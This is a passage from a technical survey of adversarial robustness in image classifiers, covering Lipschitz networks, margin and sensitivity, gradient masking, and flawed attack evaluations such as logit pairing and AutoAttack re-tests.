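| BCOP | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

SOC did best on both CIFAR datasets, LOT on Tiny ImageNet, and CPL on Imagenette, which has larger images. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall because its accuracy is consistently high and it needs only modest computation. Networks of the second-largest size usually did best, since the largest completed fewer passes through the data in 24 hours.

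They suggest that skip connections explain much of the ranking. SOC, CPL and SLL all add something to their input or subtract something from it, so information can pass through unchanged. In their account, AOL and LOT come next, because they start training as the identity, and BCOP and Cayley come last, because they have neither property. The numbers only partly fit this. SLL has a skip connection but shares last place on CIFAR-100, and LOT has none but ranks first on Tiny ImageNet. CPL shrinks distances and still does well, which rules out another explanation, that such layers train badly because their gradients fade.

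All these results are for one radius, and Prach and colleagues tuned the loss for it. AOL's ranking near the bottom on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't contradict its high certified accuracy at 108/255, which is probably due largely to a loss that favoured larger margins.

### Do these networks lack expressive power?

The low clean accuracy of early Lipschitz networks led some researchers to conclude that the constraint limits what a network can represent. Béthune and colleagues quote this claim but reject it for classification. Every ordinary network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, and dividing its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same decision on every picture, so it has the same accuracy and robustness. The constraint limits how steep the scores are but does not restrict the shape of the decision boundary.

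They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels. It reached 99.96% training accuracy, which requires a boundary complicated enough to separate pictures whose classes follow no pattern. They attribute the low accuracy in the literature partly to the default temperature. With a suitable temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz network without skip connections or batch normalisation reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. Chiron and colleagues' results with fixed-L networks are consistent with this explanation. Raising L from 1 to 128, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature, increased clean accuracy from 63.14% to 88.55%.

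The rescaling argument answers the objection about accuracy but doesn't address certificates. Dividing g by L also divides its margins by L, so the certified radii stay tiny. The network at L = 128 was the most accurate in that experiment, but it certified only 0.77% of the pictures. Users need both accuracy and large margins, and the existence of an accurate 1-Lipschitz network doesn't show that one network can have both.

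Béthune and colleagues' second argument uses the function that gives each picture its distance to the decision boundary between two classes, positive on one side and negative on the other. This signed distance is 1-Lipschitz, and its certificate equals the true distance. If every picture of one class is at least 0.6 away from every picture of the other, a boundary midway between them gives all pictures a certified radius of at least 0.3 with no errors. They cite evidence that the classes in CIFAR-10 are separated in this way. If so, accuracy and certified robustness do not conflict at radii up to half the distance between the classes.

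Such a function exists, but a network must be able to represent it and training must find it. Researchers have proved that networks with GroupSort, and residual networks with ReLU, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues note that the question remains open for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs, and that the GroupSort result is for a norm other than the l2 norm used in the certificates.

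The boundary midway between the classes depends on all possible pictures, while training sees only a sample. Adding generated pictures helps on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the limited sample is a large part of the problem there. The largest LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 92.95% of the ordinary ResNet-18 of Chiron and colleagues, and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, but it needed 512 million weights. On ImageNet the largest LipNeXt reached 57.0%, far below the 76.1% of the ordinary ResNet-50 that Çağatan and colleagues tested. The practical gap therefore remains wide on harder data, even if no theorem requires it.

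## Margin and sensitivity as the common measure

A Lipschitz network's certified radius is its margin divided by its sensitivity, up to a constant factor. Sensitivity here is the largest rate at which the network's scores can change. Adversarial training and feature losses also affect this ratio, but neither computes it. The connection is exact for a linear classifier, because a formula gives the worst perturbation.

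### The worst perturbation of a linear classifier

With two classes, a linear classifier needs only one score, w·x + b, whose sign gives the class. The score is then the lead of one class over the other, so for a correctly classified input its size is the margin. Suppose the correct class is the positive one. As in the argument behind FGSM, the worst l-infinity perturbation moves every entry by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by

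ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁.

A linear classifier with weights (2, −1) gives an input a score of 0.3, and each coordinate of the input can change by at most ε = 0.2. The worst perturbation, (−0.2, +0.2), lowers the first term by 0.4 and the second by 0.2, so the score falls to −0.3 and the decision flips. The decision is guaranteed to hold only if each coordinate changes by less than 0.3/3 = 0.1, where 3 is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

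The sum of absolute weights, 3, is also the score's Lipschitz constant when the l-infinity norm measures the input change. For an l2 budget the constant is the Euclidean length of w, √5 or 2.24, and the safe radius is 0.3/2.24 = 0.13. In both norms,

safe radius = margin / sensitivity.

Adversarial training of this classifier needs no PGD. If m is the margin, the logistic loss on the worst perturbation is

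log(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))).

In the example, the loss rises from 0.55 on the clean input to 0.85 on the perturbed one. Training can reduce the perturbed loss by raising m or by lowering ‖w‖₁, so adversarial training here penalises the Lipschitz constant. The offset used to train Lipschitz networks also subtracts a multiple of ε times the Lipschitz constant from the correct class's lead.

An ordinary weight penalty, λ‖w‖₁ added to the loss, puts the same pressure on the weights to shrink whatever the margin. Adversarial training puts the norm inside the loss, where the pressure depends on the margin left after the attack. The pressure falls from 57% of its maximum at a margin of −0.3 to 0.7% at a margin of 5, so adversarial training almost stops shrinking the weights once the examples are safely classified.

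### When the slope varies

A deep network's sensitivity varies across inputs, and near a picture x it may be far lower than elsewhere. The local Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of score change to input change within a given ball around x. Dividing the margin by the local constant of the lead gives a radius within which the decision cannot change, provided that this radius is no larger than the ball's.

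The three families change this ratio in different ways. PGD training lowers the loss at the worst point the attack finds, which can raise the margin, reduce the network's sensitivity around the picture, or both. TRADES has a separate term for each aim. Its cross-entropy term raises the margin on clean pictures, and its divergence term reduces how much the prediction changes under perturbation. A supervised contrastive loss increases the distances between classes in feature space. Lipschitz layers limit sensitivity everywhere, and their training loss then rewards a larger margin.

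High sensitivity doesn't always make a classifier fragile. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of two training points from different classes and a classifier whose output jumps at the plane midway between them. The slope at the plane is infinite, so the function has no Lipschitz constant. Yet each point can move almost half the distance to the other before its class changes. A steep slope is harmless if no data points lie near it. But if two points from different classes are very close together, any function that fits both must be steep between them.

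A Lipschitz bound also limits how much an attack can raise the loss. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove this for an L-Lipschitz function with one output, squared loss and l2 perturbations of length up to ρ:

training loss under attack ≤ (√(clean training loss) + Lρ)².

With a clean loss of 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the attacked loss is at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09. This bound covers only training examples, so a network can satisfy it and still do badly on attacked test images.

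### Separated features and the extractor's stretch

For a classifier made of a feature extractor and a head, the ratio takes a form that explains much of what happened to the contrastive networks. Khalid and Paaßen, in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, state it as a theorem. Suppose the head keeps its decision for every feature change of length up to r, and the extractor stretches distances from x by at most a factor of L. Then the whole classifier keeps its decision for every pixel change of length up to

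r / L.

A pixel change no longer than r/L moves the features by at most L · r/L = r, which does not change the head's prediction. With r = 1.2 and L = 4, the guaranteed radius is 0.3. The bound L only needs to hold around x.

Rescaling all the features changes r and L by the same factor, so r/L stays the same. For this reason, Khan and colleagues, who extend this work, warn against simply choosing the smallest possible L. A smaller L also brings the classes closer together in feature space, so the radius does not grow in proportion to 1/L. At L = 0 every picture has the same features and the head can't tell the classes apart.

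A contrastive loss on clean images raises r but doesn't constrain L. Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 keeps any two within a distance of 2, which limits how far apart classes can be but not how far a small pixel change can move a vector within that range. The supervised contrastive networks could therefore have well-separated classes and still lose all their accuracy at 8/255. Adversarial Feature Alignment also trains against local stretching, because its attack searches for pixel changes that move the features a long way.

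Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, study the extreme case of an extractor with no limit on its stretch. Their attacker can move a feature vector any distance, but only along a random direction. They prove that if the classifier must label every feature vector, the attacker can fool it with probability close to one half on nearly all examples of at least one class, however far apart the classes are. The classifier must divide the whole feature space among the classes, so at least one class occupies no more than half of any very large ball. A long random move from an example of that class leaves its region about half the time.

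Separation becomes useful again if the classifier can abstain. Balcan and colleagues give an image the label of its nearest training example only when the distance between them in feature space is below a threshold, and abstain otherwise. The attacker must then move the image close to a training example of another class, and a random line in a high-dimensional space seldom passes that close. On supervised and self-supervised contrastive features, this rule did much better than classifiers that couldn't abstain. However, a real attacker isn't limited to random directions. They also count abstaining on an attacked image as a successful defence, whereas attacked accuracy requires the correct label.

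### Sensitivity measured across training methods

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured local sensitivity in networks from several training methods. Their measure is

average over test pictures of max over x′ in the ball of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞,

where the numerator adds up the absolute changes in all outputs. They searched for the maximum with ten PGD-like steps, so the true values may be higher.

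Besides ordinary training, PGD training and TRADES, they tested two penalties that don't use adversarial examples in the classification loss. Gradient regularisation penalises a loss that is steep around each picture, and locally linear regularisation penalises one that isn't linear there. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, where the attack is ten-step PGD with perturbations of up to 0.031. The accuracy on attacked training pictures is the test accuracy plus the gap they reported.

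| Training method | Clean, test | PGD, test | PGD, training pictures | Local Lipschitz value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.74% | 21.32% | 25.26% | 28.53 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.44% | 22.05% | 26.55% | 94.68 |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.51% | 43.51% | 93.45% | 26.23 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 88.26% | 28.01 |
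| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 94.30% | 22.42 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 91.23% | 13.05 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the more robust methods mostly produce less sensitive networks. The extremes support this, since ordinary training gives by far the highest sensitivity and TRADES with β = 6 the lowest. Between these extremes, sensitivity predicts robustness poorly. Gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 have almost the same sensitivity, but TRADES has twice the accuracy under attack.

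Yang and colleagues don't report the margin. Multiplying a network's scores by a constant changes the local Lipschitz value without changing any decision, so equal values need not mean equal robustness. A network can also satisfy a penalty on slope by lowering its margin along with its sensitivity. This may have happened to the network with gradient regularisation, which was fragile even on its training pictures. The results on Restricted ImageNet show more clearly that a more sensitive network can be more robust. TRADES with β = 1 was more than twice as sensitive as gradient regularisation there (2,145 against 887) but more accurate under attack (79.90% against 62.14%).

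Reducing sensitivity too far can lower accuracy under attack. On MNIST, the smaller of two networks had its lowest sensitivity, 2.87, after TRADES training with β = 6, and its accuracy under attack was 93.68%. After PGD training, its sensitivity was higher, at 8.84, but its accuracy under attack was also higher, at 97.21%.

All these robustness scores come from ten-step PGD. Yang and colleagues report similar conclusions from a second attack aimed at several wrong classes, but they did not use AutoAttack. A stronger attack is unlikely to close the large gap between the two regularisers and adversarial training. It could not raise the regularisers' scores, so the adversarially trained networks would have to fall by at least 20 points.

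The column for training pictures also shows a weakness of adversarial training. After PGD training, the network classified 93% of attacked training pictures correctly but only 44% of attacked test pictures. It had enough capacity to be robust around the pictures it was trained on, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new ones. This looks like the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described.

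Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, reduced the gap for TRADES. With β = 6 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% and lowered the local Lipschitz value from 13.05 to 8.13, with almost no change in clean accuracy. For PGD training on the same dataset, dropout made the network slightly less accurate under attack and more sensitive, raising the local Lipschitz value from 26.23 to 31.59. On SVHN, dropout helped both methods.

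### Whether separated classes permit accuracy and robustness

If the failure lies in generalisation, a network that is both accurate and robust may exist even though current training doesn't find it. Yang and colleagues argue that such a network does exist. They call a dataset r-separated if pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart. In l-infinity distance, the closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels are 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. The smallest distance between a test picture and a training picture of another class is 0.220. For SVHN the smallest distance is 0.094, after removing three duplicate or very noisy examples from 73,257.

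From separation they construct a classifier. Give each class i the score

−(distance from x to the nearest picture of class i) / r,

where "the nearest picture" ranges over every picture the class could contain. A picture of class y has a score of 0 for y, and at most −2 for every other class, because the others are at least 2r away. Moving the picture by less than r changes each distance by less than r, and so each score by less than 1. The correct class therefore keeps its lead. The margin is 2 and the lead can change by at most 2/r per unit of distance, so the ratio of margin to sensitivity is exactly r. If the CIFAR-10 measurement held for all possible pictures, r would be 0.106, more than three times the budget.

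The TRADES toy example, which forces a choice between accuracy and robustness, does not contradict this, because its classes occupy touching intervals with no gap between them. Yang and colleagues make the same argument about an earlier theoretical example, in which the classes overlap and accuracy conflicts with robustness only when ε is at least as large as the distance between the class centres.

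Yang and colleagues' own theorem has a similar gap between assumption and data, since it concerns every picture a class could contain, while they measured only a training set and a test set. They acknowledge this and reply that close pairs of pictures from different classes must at least be too rare to appear in these test sets. That supports the possibility of high robust accuracy on the benchmarks, though not necessarily on every possible picture.

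Park and colleagues object that classes are separated in pixel space but not clustered. They define a class as R-clustered if its pictures are all within 2R of one another, and a dataset as aligned if it is r-separated and R-clustered with r > R. In an aligned dataset, every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another, so a nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors. Real datasets are far from aligned. In CIFAR-10 the smallest distance between classes is 0.211, while the largest distance within a class is 1.0. The nearest training picture in l-infinity distance has the wrong label for 81.77% of CIFAR-10 test pictures and 95.47% of CIFAR-100 ones. Park and colleagues conclude that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is inherent in the input space after all, and that training has to align the features instead.

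The nearest-neighbour errors are strong evidence that pixel distance is a bad guide to class, but they don't refute the existence claim. The classifier of Yang and colleagues uses distances to the complete classes, not to a finite training sample, and they point out that the two differ on any finite sample. Alignment is also a much stronger condition than an accurate classifier needs, since a class can be spread out and oddly shaped and still lie entirely on its own side of a boundary. The within-class distance of 1.0 means little, because two images are that far apart in l-infinity whenever one pixel value is 0 in one and 1 in the other.

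The objection does show that separation offers little help in finding the boundary. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this precise in a "No Free Robustness" theorem. It describes a family of data distributions for which a fully robust classifier always exists and an ordinary learning algorithm always finds a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy. That still doesn't make the robust classifier learnable from data. In the construction, the sign of one input coordinate gives the label, which makes the clean problem easy, but the robust answer depends on an arbitrary function over the corners of a high-dimensional cube. A 30-dimensional cube has about a billion corners, and examples from some of them give no information about the rest. Photographs are surely more regular than this, but how much more is an empirical question.

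Network size is a further obstacle. According to More and colleagues' summary of the "law of robustness", a network that fits noisy data while keeping a small Lipschitz constant needs more weights than the number of examples times the number of input dimensions, which is far more than it needs just to fit the data. For CIFAR-10, that product is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. This figure isn't a threshold, because the law leaves out constants and makes assumptions about the data, but it is consistent with the finding that the best Lipschitz networks are very large.

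### Three heads with and without a sampled penalty

Khan and colleagues tested the composition theorem by varying both parts of the ratio. Their penalty on the extractor φ takes a noisy copy x′ of each training picture x and adds

max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² − L²‖x − x′‖²)

to the loss. It costs one extra forward pass per batch, far less than PGD training. They set L to 0.032 and the weight of the penalty to 10, then froze the extractor and attached one of three heads: an ordinary linear layer, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest gap between classes, or a prototype head.

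The prototype head stores one example picture per class and chooses the class whose prototype has the closest features. Its safe radius in feature space is

½ · (distance to the nearest wrong prototype − distance to the correct prototype),

because moving the features by r changes each distance by at most r. If the distances are 5 and 3, the radius is 1.

On MNIST, the penalty and the prototype head worked well together. The combination kept 52.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD at 0.20, where all three networks without the penalty fell to nearly zero. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, adding the penalty raised the average l2 length of the perturbation needed to change a decision from 1.57 to 2.93 for the prototype head and from 0.91 to 1.79 for the other two.

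The result only partly held for photographs. On CIFAR-10, the average length of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation for the prototype head was 0.194 both with and without the penalty, although the penalised version did best under FGSM and PGD. On Imagenette, the length rose only from 0.387 to 0.414, which is within one standard deviation, and the penalised SVM beat the penalised prototype head under PGD. The paper is inconsistent about the linear and SVM heads on CIFAR-10, reporting a clear gain at small budgets in its results but no gain in its discussion.

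The penalty also failed to enforce its own limit. The table gives the share of sampled pairs that broke it and the average stretch, which should not exceed 0.032:

| Dataset | Penalty weight | Pairs over the limit | Average stretch | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 86.7% | 0.049 | 98.47% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25.2% | 0.028 | 98.32% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4.1% | 0.021 | 98.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100.0% | 0.200 | 78.12% |
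| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.2% | 0.081 | 75.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40.1% | 0.034 | 67.00% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98.3% | 0.103 | 76.36% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55.1% | 0.041 | 66.49% |
| Imagenette | 100 | 13.1% | 0.023 | 30.69% |

At the chosen weight of 10, 95% of the CIFAR-10 pairs broke the limit. Raising the weight from 1 to 100 enforced the limit better but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette.

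Even these figures understate the worst-case stretch, because random noise rarely points in the direction that the extractor stretches most. The CIFAR-10 extractor produces 64 features from 3,072 pixel values. If it is roughly linear over the sampled distance, it can respond to at most 64 independent directions of change, while the noise spreads over all 3,072. The average stretch under noise is then at most √(64/3,072), or 14%, of the maximum. An average of 0.081 therefore implies a maximum of at least 0.56, more than 17 times the intended limit. Khan and colleagues accordingly call their robustness empirical and claim no certificate.

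They also found that the choice of head mattered more than the penalty. The comparison between heads is less well controlled than the one between penalised and unpenalised extractors, because they attacked the prototype head through its own loss and the other two through cross-entropy. Part of the prototype head's advantage could come from its loss being harder to attack. Nothing in the theorem explains why an SVM, which also seeks a wide margin, should benefit less.

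Khalid and Paaßen's earlier experiments are even harder to interpret. They used only FGSM, with L = 1, and found that the penalised prototype network consistently did best. Khan and colleagues later found that the penalty has almost no effect at limits of 0.707 or above, because the extractor already satisfies them on the sampled pairs. They also report that in preliminary runs at L = 1 they had mistakenly included the penalty in the loss that the attack increased, which made the network look much more robust than it was.

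None of the six networks had adversarial training, so the study can't show whether the low-compute penalty competes with it. The available comparison favours adversarial training, though the architectures differ. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy under a longer PGD attack at the larger perturbation budget of 0.3.

### Two networks with equal clean accuracy

Clean accuracy usually changes along with the Lipschitz constant, so the constant's effect on robustness is hard to isolate. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared two small fully connected networks with about 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Under l2 attacks on 2,000 test images, the network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the allowed perturbation grew.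 Its average probability for the correct class started lower but fell slowly, while the other network's fell sharply.

The bounds use a norm that divides out the number of inputs and outputs. In plain l2 distances over the 3,072 inputs and ten scores, they become about 0.87 and 435, so the constrained network is in effect 1-Lipschitz. A bound 500 times smaller doesn't make the constrained network 500 times as robust. Its lower confidence on clean pictures suggests smaller margins, which would offset part of the gain. Both bounds are also products of layer norms, and the unconstrained network's bound may overestimate its true Lipschitz constant by much more.

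The two networks were matched on accuracy but trained differently. The constrained network used Muon, an optimiser that limits the size of each weight update, and a cap on the singular values of its weights. The other used AdamW, a more common optimiser, with ordinary weight decay. The experiment therefore supports a link between low sensitivity and robustness at equal accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the cap alone caused the greater robustness. Because both networks were only 45% accurate, it also can't show whether the link holds for networks accurate enough to use.

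In the same paper, a language model with 145 million weights matched the accuracy of its ordinary counterpart only when its Lipschitz bound rose to 10²⁶⁴. Yet its largest activation on a large batch of text was 160, against 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case the bound describes.

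## Test flaws that change the ranking

Some training methods make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, so a weak attack can rank a weak method first. A weak attack would still rank the methods correctly if it missed the same share of adversarial examples on every network.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues found this with logit squeezing, which penalises large class scores and uses no adversarial examples in training (*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2018). They trained 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 test pictures at an l-infinity budget of 16/255, twice the usual budget. An attack with 100 starts tries 100 random starting points per picture and succeeds if any of them causes a misclassification. The 400-step attacks also took larger steps.

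| Training method | Clean | PGD, 10 steps, 1 start | PGD, 400 steps, 1 start | PGD, 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 81.7% | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial training | 65.7% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Logit squeezing has 16 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training and leads it by 11 points under ten-step PGD, but trails it by 5 points under the strongest attack. Its accuracy fell even more on MNIST, from 70.6% to 5.0%, while adversarial training's fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%.

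### Gradient masking and its signs

A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples. For example, the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero when class scores are very large. Croce and Hein made PGD work much better on a network with this problem just by dividing the scores by a constant.

The loss can also have many local maxima, so PGD may stop at a low one. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD from 10,000 random points around individual MNIST digits. With ten classes, a final loss above −ln(0.1), or about 2.30, guarantees a misclassification, because the correct class then has a probability below one tenth and some other class must have a higher one. For some digits, only a few starts reached that loss.

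A third kind of network has scores that jump as the input changes, so the gradient at a point is a poor guide to how the scores change nearby. One such defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein reduced this to 32.34% with their best gradient attack and to 20.44% with the gradient-free Square Attack. With more queries and restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 pictures.

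Several test results suggest masking:

- **FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does.** PGD searches the same ball with many steps, so a well-set PGD attack should do at least as well as a single step.
- **Accuracy stays up however large the budget becomes.** At an l-infinity budget of 0.5, where the attacker can turn every picture grey, accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%.
- **An attack without gradients beats one with full access to the network.** The gradients should help the attacker.
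- **Accuracy keeps falling with more steps, more starts or much larger steps.** Croce and Hein found that PGD with a step of 2ε, which jumps about the ball almost like a random search, worked best mainly on networks that mask gradients.

These results can also come from a badly configured attack, such as one with too few steps. Either way, the measured accuracy is too high and the network needs a stronger test. A network that produces these results may still have some robustness. On MNIST, Square Attack was at least as strong as Croce and Hein's gradient attacks on all nine networks, including the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which still kept 88.56% accuracy.

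The absence of these signs is weak reassurance. One CIFAR-10 network had 56.64% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 61.30% under Square Attack, which is the normal order, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 34.22%.

### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which proposed matching the class scores of clean and perturbed pictures, claimed state-of-the-art accuracy under both white-box and black-box attacks. On ImageNet, at an l-infinity budget of 16/255, it claimed 27.9% accuracy for its method, against 1.5% for adversarial training. Both figures are for targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong class and so are easier to survive than attacks that may produce any wrong class.

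In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the network that the defence's developers had released. Raising the PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the developers' own test code lowered the network's accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack cut accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen class on 98.6% of pictures. An untargeted attack cut accuracy to 0.1%. The loss around the pictures was sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network, and PGD needed more steps, but it still succeeded almost every time.

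Engstrom and colleagues also point out that the method departs from the min-max objective. It applies the classification loss to clean images, and its training attack pushes them towards a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss on the correct one. Training therefore doesn't directly lower the worst loss in the ball.

The developers accepted the result for the released network but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from other, unreleased networks. So nobody has independently confirmed the 27.9%, but nobody has shown what those networks would score either. Mosbach and colleagues add that the developers mainly recommended combining the pairing penalty with ordinary adversarial training, and the released network did not use that combination.

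Mosbach and colleagues tested logit pairing combined with adversarial training, and the gain depended on the setting. On Tiny ImageNet, under their strongest attack, logit pairing raised accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5% when half of each training batch was adversarial. When the whole batch was adversarial, it raised accuracy only from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. On MNIST, adding it to full adversarial training raised accuracy under the usual PGD attack from 95.2% to 96.6%, but lowered accuracy under the strongest attack from 88.0% to 85.7%. Logit pairing may add a little robustness, but far less than originally claimed. They leave open whether these gains are real or appear only because the loss is harder for an attack to maximize.

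### Forty-nine published models under AutoAttack

Logit pairing was one of many such cases. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers, 43 trained for l-infinity budgets and six for l2. Accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of the models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for eight. Their introduction mentions two exceptions, but their tables contain only one, where the difference is 0.03 points. They also tested nine cases of randomised defences, whose output varies from run to run. All nine scored lower than reported, seven by more than 10 points.

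The corrections changed the order of the methods. The table shows some of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks tested at 8/255, with their ranks among those 25:

| Training method | Reported | AutoAttack | Rank as reported | Rank under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.45% | 1 | 17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 26.93% | 2 | 22 |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled pictures | 62.5% | 59.53% | 3 | 1 |
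| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.64% | 4 | 16 |
| PGD training with early stopping | 58% | 53.42% | 6 | 4 |
| PGD training by Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.04% | 17 | 10 |

Adversarial interpolation and bilateral adversarial training both change how training perturbations or labels are made. Adversarial interpolation beat the network of Mądry and colleagues by more than 21 points in the reported results, but trailed it by more than 7 under AutoAttack. Feature scattering, which had shown signs of gradient masking in its own paper, lost 24 points under AutoAttack.

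Among the defences that act on hidden features, the latent adversarial training of Kumari and colleagues lost only about four points, while a defence that restricts where each class's hidden features may lie fell from 32.32% to 0.28%. One likely reason is that Kumari and colleagues also used adversarial training on the pixels.

Small drops in these comparisons need some caution because some papers had measured accuracy on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some networks from the published code. They also couldn't test defences whose developers didn't supply a model or code, so the 49 models are not a random sample. None of this could plausibly explain drops of 30 points.

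### C-LEAD

A recent contrastive defence shows how to read a table before anyone has run a stronger attack. Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025), in *C-LEAD*, pre-train a feature extractor on CIFAR-10 with a contrastive loss. It pulls the features of each picture towards those of two perturbed copies, one from PGD and one from the Carlini-Wagner attack, and pushes them away from those of other pictures. They then freeze the extractor and train a linear head. Their results for a ResNet-50 are as follows:

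| Attack | Before, ε = 0.03 | After, ε = 0.03 | After, ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 18.47% | 55.28% | 50.86% |
| PGD | 15.59% | 68.67% | 57.56% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 16.40% | 59.85% | 52.20% |

Before the contrastive training, PGD is stronger than FGSM, as expected. Afterwards, FGSM is stronger by 13 points. Ghosh and colleagues explain that FGSM is an "unseen" attack, because training included PGD and Carlini-Wagner perturbations but not FGSM ones. That could well be why the network handles PGD perturbations better. But the 68.67% accuracy under PGD still overstates the network's robustness, because an attacker may use any perturbation within the budget, including those from FGSM. Robust accuracy at 0.03 is therefore at most 55.28%, the accuracy under FGSM, and would be lower if PGD or Carlini-Wagner succeeded on some pictures that FGSM failed on.

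The results for the network before contrastive training also raise doubts about the attack. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, ten-step PGD reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0.00% accuracy at almost the same budget, but here PGD left 15.59%. The paper doesn't state the number or size of the PGD steps, so the attack may have been weak. Accuracy also falls slowly as the budget grows, with the FGSM score dropping only 4.4 points between 0.03 and 0.08 (about 20/255). Two budgets can't show whether accuracy would stay up however large the budget became, but a quick test at 0.5 would.

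The comparison with other methods has further problems. Ghosh and colleagues took the baseline scores from other papers, which used ResNets of different depths and may have used different attack settings. C-LEAD has the highest score under PGD, 1.9 points above a self-supervised contrastive method at 66.76%. Under FGSM, that method scores 67.59%, more than 12 points above C-LEAD. If the four methods with scores for both attacks were ranked by their lower score, C-LEAD would drop from first to third. The adversarial training and TRADES baselines also score lower under FGSM than under PGD, so their numbers may not be reliable either.

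Ghosh and colleagues give no AutoAttack result for C-LEAD, but this does not prove that the method fails. C-LEAD trains on adversarial examples, as does Adversarial Feature Alignment, which kept 52.05% accuracy under AutoAttack. The finished C-LEAD classifier still needs to be tested with AutoAttack and with PGD runs that use more steps and many starts.

### Attacking the wrong loss

An attack with enough steps can still fail if it raises the wrong quantity. In the preliminary runs by Khan and colleagues mentioned above, the attack raised the stretch penalty along with the classification loss, although the penalty works against the attack.

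When the penalty's gradient conflicts with that of the classification loss, the sign step in FGSM and PGD can move a pixel a full step in the wrong direction. Suppose the gradient of the classification loss at one pixel is +0.3, so the attacker should brighten it. If the penalty's gradient there is −0.5, the sum is −0.2 and the attack darkens the pixel instead. The penalty plays no part in the network's decision after training, so an attacker has no reason to include it. Khan and colleagues removed it from the attack in their final experiments.

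Tests of contrastive methods can go wrong in a similar way because the loss that trains the extractor differs from the rule that assigns the class. Suppose a classifier chooses the nearest of two prototypes in feature space, the correct one at (0, 0) and the wrong one at (4, 0). A picture has features (0, 1), and the attacker can move them by 2.5 in any direction. Moving them straight away from the correct prototype leads to (0, 3.5), which is 3.5 from the correct prototype and 5.3 from the wrong one, so the picture is still classified correctly. Moving them towards the wrong prototype leads to (2.5, 1), where the distances are 2.7 and 1.8, so the picture is misclassified. A test that only moved features away from their own class would therefore count this picture as robust.

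The attack therefore has to target the classifier as deployed, including its head. Attacking a linear head and then testing the perturbations on a prototype head is only a transfer attack. For a prototype classifier, the attack can increase the distance to the correct prototype minus the distance to the nearest wrong one. This difference is positive exactly when the classifier errs. Another option is to use the negative distance to each class's nearest prototype as that class's score and run AutoAttack as usual. Khan and colleagues instead attacked the prototype head's training loss, which passes a distance-based quantity through a sigmoid. A sigmoid is nearly flat at both ends, so its gradient can become very small on confidently classified pictures.

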